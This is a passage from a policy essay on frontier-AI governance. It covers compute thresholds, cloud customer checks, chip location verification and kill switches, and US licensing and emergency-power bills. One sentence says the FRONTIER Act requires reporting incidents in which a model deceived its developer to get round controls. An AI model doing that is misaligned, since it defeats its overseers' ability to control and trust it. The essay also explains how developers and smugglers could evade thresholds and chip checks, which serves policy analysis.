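| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | The model's existence, risk assessments and serious incidents, to the European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

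The executive order also required owners of a computing cluster to report its location and capacity if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting. That seems generous for a scheme that lasted 15 months, and Ansari concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had reason to cheat. Both the European and American rules depend on figures that companies supply about themselves.

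Groups that received longtermist money had a part in all four. Politico reported in December 2023 that people at RAND had helped draft the executive order, in a year when Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million. The Secure AI Project and Encode were two of SB 53's three official sponsors, and both supported the RAISE Act. The Secure AI Project is clearly a longtermist organization, since its co-founder Nick Beckstead wrote a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. Encode is a borderline case because it began as a student campaign about biased algorithms and still works on issues such as deepfakes. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute lobbied to bring general-purpose models into the AI Act, whose first draft had hardly mentioned them.

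SB 53's strongest enforcement power is a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general must seek in court. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that clause. The European Commission has much more power. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and, if necessary, require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, and can argue from the start that the presumption should not apply to its model.

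### How much is 10^26 FLOP?

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

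Suppose a company trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over the American threshold. Later fine-tuning or other modifications that used about 11 per cent as much computing power as the original run would also do so, because SB 53 counts them towards the total.

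The calculation assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only a small fraction. If the same model used 50 billion parameters per token, the total would fall to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a model's advertised size whether the law applies to it.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on rented H100 chips would cost about $140 million to $210 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, each rented for $2 to $3. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about a month. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that anyone could run without monitoring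 under MIRI's draft treaty, would need nearly 500 years.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the number above the threshold can only be estimated. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have almost certainly crossed it. Amazon, Microsoft and the larger Chinese developers may have. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is five to fifteen companies worldwide.

The number will probably grow. According to Ansari, training compute for leading systems doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold about every 20 months. He also cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26. The AI Act permits such a change but contains no formula for it. A fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies, but it would take a very long time to cover a hobbyist with a $2,000 computer.

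### Identity checks in the cloud

If a company rents chips instead of buying them, its cloud provider may be the only outsider that knows how much computing power it uses. Know-your-customer checks could extend to cloud providers as well as biotech suppliers.

The American version began as a response to foreign hackers renting American servers, not as a longtermist proposal. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify customers' identities. Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to also make providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce published a draft rule combining both requirements in January 2024, but had not adopted it when Biden left office and seems not to have done so since.

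That draft applied to rented servers and storage generally, with no minimum amount of compute for the identity checks. It would therefore have covered many people with no connection to frontier AI, such as someone paying a few dollars a month to host a website. Providers would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have needed a way to tell which customers were foreign, so Americans would have faced some checks too.

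In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a narrower proposal that cloud companies verify customers who used compute on the scale of frontier training. In Ansari's account, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning came at 1 per cent of 10^26 FLOP, it would apply to customers who had spent roughly $1.4 million to $2.1 million on H100 time, which few private individuals do.

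Providers would not need much new equipment, because they already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Ansari describes software that used such signals to recognize AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. A cloud company can therefore often learn what sort of work a customer is doing without reading any of it. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software performs against customers who disguise their work.

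The most obvious way for a developer to evade Egan and Heim's scheme is to split a training run between providers, each of which would see only a harmless fraction. To catch this, the providers would have to share customer records with one another or send them to the government. A central file on everyone who rents many chips, listing each customer's owners, staff and stated purposes, would threaten privacy more than separate files at several companies. A government could also use it to find out what its critics were building. The best reply to the privacy objection is to set a high threshold for inclusion, so that the file covers hundreds or thousands of organizations instead of millions of people, but this works only as long as the threshold stays high.

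### Where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would apply to hardware after it leaves the United States. American rules forbid the export of the best AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by shipping through third countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who describes shell companies in places such as Malaysia that import chips legally, relabel them, send them to China and vanish. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

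*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS in 2024, helped to popularise a technical remedy for chip smuggling. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. Satellite positioning would work less well, because its signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and are easier to fake.

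The check shows that a particular chip is within some distance of a server. It doesn't reveal the chip's street address, what the chip is computing, or for whom. This is good for privacy but makes the check less useful, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia. Another bill now before Congress deals with that kind of remote access.

Estimates of the cost have risen. In 2024, IAPS thought a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Transformer, IAPS later estimated that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either sum is small beside the value of the chips. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology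 at Georgetown University, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, so it is not a hostile source. The three expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but think people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. They would pair the checks with physical inspections.

A central registry, which IAPS suggests, could supplement the pings. Ansari describes how such a registry might track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Registering these chips is easier than registering most goods because fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant generations in 2023. The model bills on AI licensing also provide for a hardware registry.

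Congress has loosened the Chip Security Act since Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A later draft at the House Rules Committee would also accept on-site audits, or an American company's certification that it still controls its chips. Huizenga's 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and "robust consultation with the public". A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

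It was close to passing at the start of December 2026, but was not yet law as of 5 December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that package because he wants the defence money.

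The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has campaigned for the bill and stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, published work on chip smuggling in 2023 and on governable chips in 2024, though like RAND it only partly counts as a longtermist organization. But the bill would have had powerful supporters without any of these groups. Dorsey (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Sen. Banks, describes the three chip bills as the top priorities of lawmakers who want to cut China off from AI chips. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged. IAPS and its allies contributed a method and arguments, but rivalry with China was probably the reason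 for most of the votes.

### Meters and off-switches inside the chip

Some researchers would go further and have chips count their own operations, so that a regulator could check the training compute a company reports. Ansari compares three designs for this.

The cheapest design would reuse the performance counters already in an H100, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But engineers included them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's low-level software could probably tamper with them. A second design comes from James Petrie, a compute-security expert at the Future of Life Institute. It scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add up to about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance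 runs out, the block disrupts the chip's logic until an authorized party sends a new licence. The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a case that detects tampering. This processor could record how much compute a run used and perhaps which data went into it.

A plain counter would reveal little about a person using a chatbot. A guarantee processor that inspects instructions and data could reveal far more, unless it were designed to prove specific facts and disclose nothing else. Ansari thinks all of this still needs research and development. H100s can already attest to some of their own operations, but not yet when a workload is spread over many chips, as every frontier training run is. CNAS's 2024 work, which Ansari cites, estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering. Replacing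 enough of the old chips would take another four years. Identity checks, ordinary registries and software-based location checks could come much sooner.

Petrie's design would also work as an off-switch, so the critics have a point here. Ansari reports that the IAPS paper also describes "region locking", which would disable a chip that could not prove its location. Another proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Whoever issued the licences could remotely stop the work of a company or a whole country. Petrie and colleagues suggest making some operations depend on the approval of several governments, so that none could use this power alone. Nobody has worked out that arrangement in detail. These are engineering papers, so by the previous section's standard they are weaker evidence than a bill, but they come from organizations that do lobby.

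### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia attacked such ideas in August 2025, days after Chinese officials had summoned it to explain possible backdoors in its chips. It said its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It argued that a secret or remote control built into hardware is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would eventually exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the government a key to encrypted phone calls, in which researchers soon found flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers who distrust American chips might buy from Huawei.

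Supporters of the Chip Security Act correctly reply that a location ping needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the original bill also told officials to study further mechanisms, including ones that would verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill excludes consumer hardware and forbids features that could disable a chip without due process. Ordering a study of a kill switch is far from requiring one, but Nvidia's warning had some basis in the original bill.

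Its claim about practicality has held up less well. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. By November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's engineers had privately told him they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to run its location software, Fleet Intelligence, for audits by the Commerce Department, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. Part of the market will therefore be tracked even if the bill fails, with the manufacturer in charge. CSET would prefer that a certified third party run the servers,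 to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Does compute measure danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the amount of compute used to build a model does not show how dangerous it is. They note that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Chinese developers have also built leading models with chips that complied with American export rules. A compute threshold will therefore miss harmful small systems and burden harmless large ones. Gupta and Reddie add that if policy depends on infrastructure that few companies own, those companies gain influence over what regulators see and which risks they take seriously.

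Ansari lists ways a developer can deliberately stay under a compute threshold. The developer can copy a large model's abilities into a smaller one, enlarge a model after its first training, or spend the extra compute when the model answers questions instead of during training. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling.

In 2024 work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. That answers part of the criticism. SB 53 was never concerned with drone targeting systems, and the 2023 order set a much lower threshold for biological models instead of relying on one number for everything. But the filter still fails if the most dangerous model falls below the threshold, and a regulator who sees reports only from the largest companies may not notice.

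Regulators could instead look at what AI systems do and what their users intend, as Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponization would require, but they would usually have to watch people to learn their intentions. A compute threshold is cruder, but it affects almost nobody.

### Reports by companies and checks on customers

The eight questions from the previous section give quite different answers for the two groups of measures.

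| Question | Company reports (SB 53, RAISE, EU) | Location checks on exported chips | Cloud identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Perhaps 5 to 15 companies at 10^26 FLOP, more at 10^25 | Overseas owners of data-centre chips | Millions under Commerce's draft; very large users under Egan and Heim's scheme |
| What data, and any content? | Safety plans, tests and incidents | A chip's identity and rough location | Identity, payment and internet addresses, but no content |
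| Suspicion required? | No | No | No |
| Independent approval first? | No | None mentioned | No |
| Penalties? | Fines; in the EU, possible withdrawal of the model | Export enforcement | Penalties for providers, loss of service for customers |
| How long? | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| Appeal? | Courts | None mentioned for the check itself | Little for a customer whom a provider refuses |
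| Who holds the power? | State officials, the European Commission | The Commerce Department, perhaps with a third party | Providers, under Commerce's supervision |

Company reports are not mass surveillance. A report about misuse might describe what one customer did, but these laws do not require companies to hand over records of their users in general. The lack of prior approval matters little when a large corporation is describing its own product. Location checks are not mass surveillance either, if they cover data-centre chips and record only distance. If the studies required by the original bill led to workload checks or remote shutdown, the answers on data and penalties would change, and the lack of a named judge or appeal would become a serious problem.

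The Commerce Department's draft rule for cloud companies fits the definition of mass surveillance, in a mild form, because companies would have collected information about a large number of people without suspecting any of them. Banks do the same under laws against money laundering. Still, a log of internet addresses is communications data, which the judges in *Big Brother Watch* did not treat as harmless. The rule's broadest part came from Trump's executive order, not from the one that RAND staff reportedly helped write. Egan and Heim's version would leave out ordinary customers. It differs from the draft rule almost entirely in the amount of compute at which the checks begin.

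## Licences for AI developers and emergency powers

The reporting laws in California and New York mostly leave the decision to train or release a model with its developer. A licensing requirement would give that decision to the government. A developer who went ahead without a licence would break the law even if the model never harmed anybody. In American law, a ban on speech before publication is called a "prior restraint", and critics also apply the term to AI licences. Some proposals add emergency powers, which would let officials halt work they had already approved.

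### The case for a licence

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than 20 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argue that a model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither intended nor noticed, and that nobody can reliably prevent people from misusing a model after its release. Dangerous models can also spread fast, because thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and some companies publish theirs.

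Anderljung and colleagues conclude that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. They want safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement. They say a regulator could fine developers or, more strictly, require a licence to release a model or even to train one. They warn that licensing could slow useful work and protect large companies from competition, and they would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where lighter rules look inadequate. They mention 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold.

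Their paper doesn't specify who would issue the licences, on what grounds officials could refuse one, or what would happen to people who went ahead without one. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobby group that started in June 2023, answered all three questions in a model bill.

### The Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024

The Center posted the bill on its website in March 2024 and formally announced it in April. Its introductory page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), links the bill to one part of a 284-page action plan that the company Gladstone AI had written for the State Department. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly supports strict AI regulation, later went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

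A new federal agency would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, would start in the lowest tier and face no restrictions. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would have fallen just below this limit, at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine days after the Center's announcement, Meta released a Llama 3 model of the same size, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit.

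A model above the threshold would normally start as "medium-concern". Its developers would tell the agency in advance who was training it, where, for what purpose and with how much compute, and would then test it every month. If it scored 80 per cent on any of the benchmarks in the bill, it would become "high-concern", and they would have to stop and get permits to continue.

A high-concern system would require separate permits for each collection of chips, the training of each model, possession of each set of weights and deployment to each group of users. A company would have to apply again to add a feature it had not listed in its training application or to substantially change who could use the model. A grandfather clause would cover existing systems. The agency would have a year to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to write deployment requirements for it. Among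 other things, the agency would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was safe. Mowshowitz thought no such system could pass at present, so this tier would amount to a ban.

The bill would leave most of the criteria for a permit to the agency. Officials would score each application on matters such as protection against theft, the plan for halting training if something unexpected happened, and the applicant's record of predicting what its models could do. They would also score the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz, who liked much of the bill, was uneasy about this. A company could satisfy every written requirement and still lose its permit because officials did not trust it, and he thought the clause could be used to refuse Elon Musk or exclude newcomers.

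Three randomly chosen "AI Judges", human officials appointed by the head of the agency, would decide each application within 60 days. A company that lost could go to an appeal board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this gave developers too many chances, since the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.

Someone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions, lied in an application or defied an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. Mowshowitz pointed out that this gives a developer who expects a refusal a reason not to apply.

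One part of the bill could affect people who don't develop AI. According to Neil Chilson's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, the bill would create a registry of high-performance AI chips and make it a crime to buy, sell, give away or transport even one covered chip without the right form. The number of people affected would depend on which chips count as high-performance, and Mowshowitz complained that the bill was not specific enough about this.

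### Emergencies, Congress and the courts

Section 16 of the bill would let the president declare an emergency of up to a year over a national-security risk from AI. Extending it would take an act of Congress. In this respect the bill is stricter than ordinary American emergency law, which lets a president renew a declaration every year without asking Congress.

During the emergency the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and stop all frontier AI work. It could also take any other action consistent with the rest of the bill that the administrator, who heads the agency, thought necessary against "an imminent major security risk". Chilson adds that officials could destroy hardware, take possession of buildings and post guards to remove "any unauthorized persons", with help from the FBI and federal marshals. Even outside emergencies, the administrator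 could compel testimony, conduct raids and demand evidence for "proactive" investigations.

The bill would also weaken the usual checks on the agency. Congress normally has 60 days to examine a major new regulation before it takes effect, but the administrator could skip the wait by telling Congress that delay would leave a major security risk in place. Congress could still reject the rule by resolution, which normally bars an agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. But the bill would treat a rule as new if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the agency could reissue it at 8 × 10^24, and Congress would have to pass another resolution to stop it. Mowshowitz, who defended most of this part of the bill, called that provision "shenanigans" and wanted it deleted.

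Courts would also have less power to overturn rules that tightened a definition or a scoring criterion. A judge could set aside such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Rules that loosened a requirement would not have this protection.

The severability clause, which sets out what courts should do if part of the law is unconstitutional, attracted the most ridicule. It would have judges amend an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it down, so that the law still reduces security risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". This is an odd request, because American judges do not normally rewrite statutes. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic of the bill, overstated the clause when he read it as almost literally a claim that AI is too frightening for the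 constitution to apply. Mowshowitz supported the clause because he thought judges should be able to amend laws in this way.

### What Chilson and Green-Lowe disputed

Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. In his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (July 2024), Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, called the Reason article deeply misleading and contested three points.

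Chilson had written that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Green-Lowe's wording was wrong, because the bill lists weather forecasting among the uses that qualify for a fast-track application of less than two pages, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection and search engines. But his conclusion was closer to the truth than Chilson's, because the compute threshold would have excluded the weather models of the time. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Even at their full rated speed, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the number at which the bill's duties begin.

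Chilson also wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track every user and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, but his evidence was that such projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, neither of which addresses whether they must identify users. The bill makes knowledge of customers' real identities one of the factors for scoring applications for a permit to hold model weights. It doesn't impose a general duty on open-source projects to identify users, and most of them would fall well below the high-concern tier.

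The effect on an open model in that tier could be harsher than Chilson suggested. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for deployment and found that a model with published weights would fail five, since its developer could not trace the users, shut the model down or stop people from modifying it. Another clause forbids automatic refusals and requires officials to weigh the benefits of openness. Mowshowitz, who regards openly published high-concern models as unsafe, did not see how one could pass an honest assessment.

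The third dispute was about the length of an emergency shutdown. Chilson wrote that the administrator could close the whole frontier industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Both numbers could be right if six months is the limit for an order the president has approved, but then the administrator would not be acting alone for the whole period. Even if Green-Lowe is right, an appointed official could stop the industry for two months before any elected person had to agree. In his letter, Green-Lowe didn't dispute Chilson's account of the raids, the seizures or the chip registry.

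### The 2025 revision and the Center's closure

The Center published a milder version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. In an appeal for donations the next month, Green-Lowe described it as a more "Republican-friendly" scheme that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The act exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). Spent on a single run with rented H100s, $1 billion would buy roughly 5 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, at least 500 times the amount at which the 2024 bill's duties began.

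| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where duties begin | 10^24 FLOP | $1 billion of spending on training |
| Who examines a model | Panels of three officials | Private auditors, whose work a federal office reviews |
| Chip reporting | Anyone who trades a covered chip | Wholesalers who sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Strict liability, with possible punitive damages | Only groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
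| Emergency powers | Seizure, shutdown, moratorium | Intervention, with compensation for innocent parties |

Green-Lowe's appeal contains the best argument for writing emergency powers into law. He worried that a rogue AI or a reckless developer might do its damage within days or weeks, before Congress could pass a statute. Without a plan, he argued, officials might hesitate because they did not know what they were allowed to do, or panic and nationalize every advanced AI company over a marginal threat. Mowshowitz reasoned similarly about the first bill. He disliked states of emergency, but expected any president who saw an imminent catastrophe to act with or without a statute, so he preferred powers with written limits.

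Critics can also draw on the same appeal. Green-Lowe wrote that the Center's proposals were "already as intense as we can make them" without losing Congress's attention. The Center was not asking for a pause in AI development, but he wanted the government to gather the data and hire the people it would need to impose one later. Muehlhauser's 2023 list also includes this argument for building capacity early. Green-Lowe expected strong legislation to depend on either a mass movement or a disaster. His examples of disasters that had made radical laws possible included the attacks of September 2001, which led to the Patriot Act. Cremer and Kemp cite the same law as a warning. Green-Lowe was describing how Congress behaves, not praising the act, but he did intend to have a bill ready for such a moment. *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center's page about the revised bill, describes it as ambitious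 by the standards of Congress and roughly the minimum that humanity needs.

The Center counts as a longtermist organization because of its aim, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it. In 2025 it applied unsuccessfully for funding from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others. It needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten and had about $150,000 left. The Center announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing for lack of money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the closure in early June 2025.

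According to Green-Lowe, several donors gave six-figure sums in 2024, the year of the harsher text, and funding collapsed in the year of the milder one. This timing doesn't support defenders of longtermism who might cite the refusals as proof that the movement rejected the bill. None of the funders gave him a specific criticism of the Center's work. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safe. Hiring mistakes at the Center probably played a part too. Still, the most detailed licensing proposal from any longtermist organization came from a small group whose staff the biggest funders chose not to pay.

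### From SB 1047 to the bills of 2026

Chilson's article also attacked SB 1047, a bill that got much further, passing the California Legislature in August 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, so longtermists certainly lobbied for it. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model.

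SB 1047 did not require a licence, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and been held accountable for that judgement afterwards. The early version of the bill created a new state division but gave it no general power to approve or refuse models, although Chilson wrote that the division could block research proposals it disliked. Legislators removed the division in August and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties mainly to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Gupta and Reddie now make a similar argument about compute thresholds. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the safety plans but drops the ban on unsafe releases.

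By 2026 some of the companies were asking for more than SB 1047 had contained. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June, and eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found OpenAI's blueprint much more specific about overriding state laws than about who would measure risks or how.

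Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape rules to its own advantage. The plan is evidence only about Anthropic, but it makes it harder to claim that only fringe zealots want a power to block training.

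Three federal proposals were before members of Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* has support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, is the named sponsor of the July text, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since produced a revised version. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that, under the July text, a new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organizations that check developers' safety plans. The licences would therefore go to inspectors instead of developers. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, including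 any in which a model deceived its developer to get round controls. Transformer says the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the Center's bill, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

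The July text of the FRONTIER Act also has a severe emergency clause. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, officials could issue a provisional order against its developer. The developer could ask for a hearing before an officer the government chose, but no court could stop the order until it became final. Anyone who disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is narrower. A cabinet secretary would first have to determine that a specified kind of incident had occurred, and could then order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of that incident.

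### Licensing without a licensing law

While Congress debated these texts, the Trump administration acted under older laws. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order states that it creates no compulsory licensing or permit requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

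Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's AI testing framework is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees that the framework is voluntary in name only. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

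Lawyers in the longtermist movement had noticed this route two years earlier. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to track and license frontier models without new legislation, and considered the export regulations among the most promising. They worked at the Institute for Law & AI, which began as the Legal Priorities Project and had openly longtermist aims. Nothing suggests that the Commerce Department took the idea from them, but a critic can fairly say that people in the movement had looked for a way to get some of the effects of licensing before Congress voted for it.

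The episode also supports Green-Lowe's case for a statute. His first bill had faults, but it set a 60-day deadline for permit decisions and gave companies an appeal board and access to the courts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, by contrast, exempts export decisions from the main statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days under a power that Congress had not designed for licensing chatbots. A badly written licensing law could still be worse, since it would apply to every developer all the time.

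### Permits and shutdowns under the eight questions

Permits and emergency powers need separate verdicts, and the action of June 2026 is a useful comparison for both.

| Question | Permits in the 2024 bill | Emergency powers in the 2024 bill | The June 2026 action |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Developers of advanced models, plus anyone trading covered chips | The frontier AI industry and people on its premises | One company and its customers |
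| What data, and any content? | Training plans, test scores, chip ownership; customers' identities count towards a score | Model weights and whatever is on seized equipment | None required by the withdrawal itself |
| Suspicion required? | No | A security risk, but no suspicion of a particular person | A security concern about the models |
| Independent approval first? | No; the agency's own panels decide | None mentioned | No |
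| Penalties? | Up to 25 years in prison | Up to 25 years in prison | Export-law penalties, including prison |
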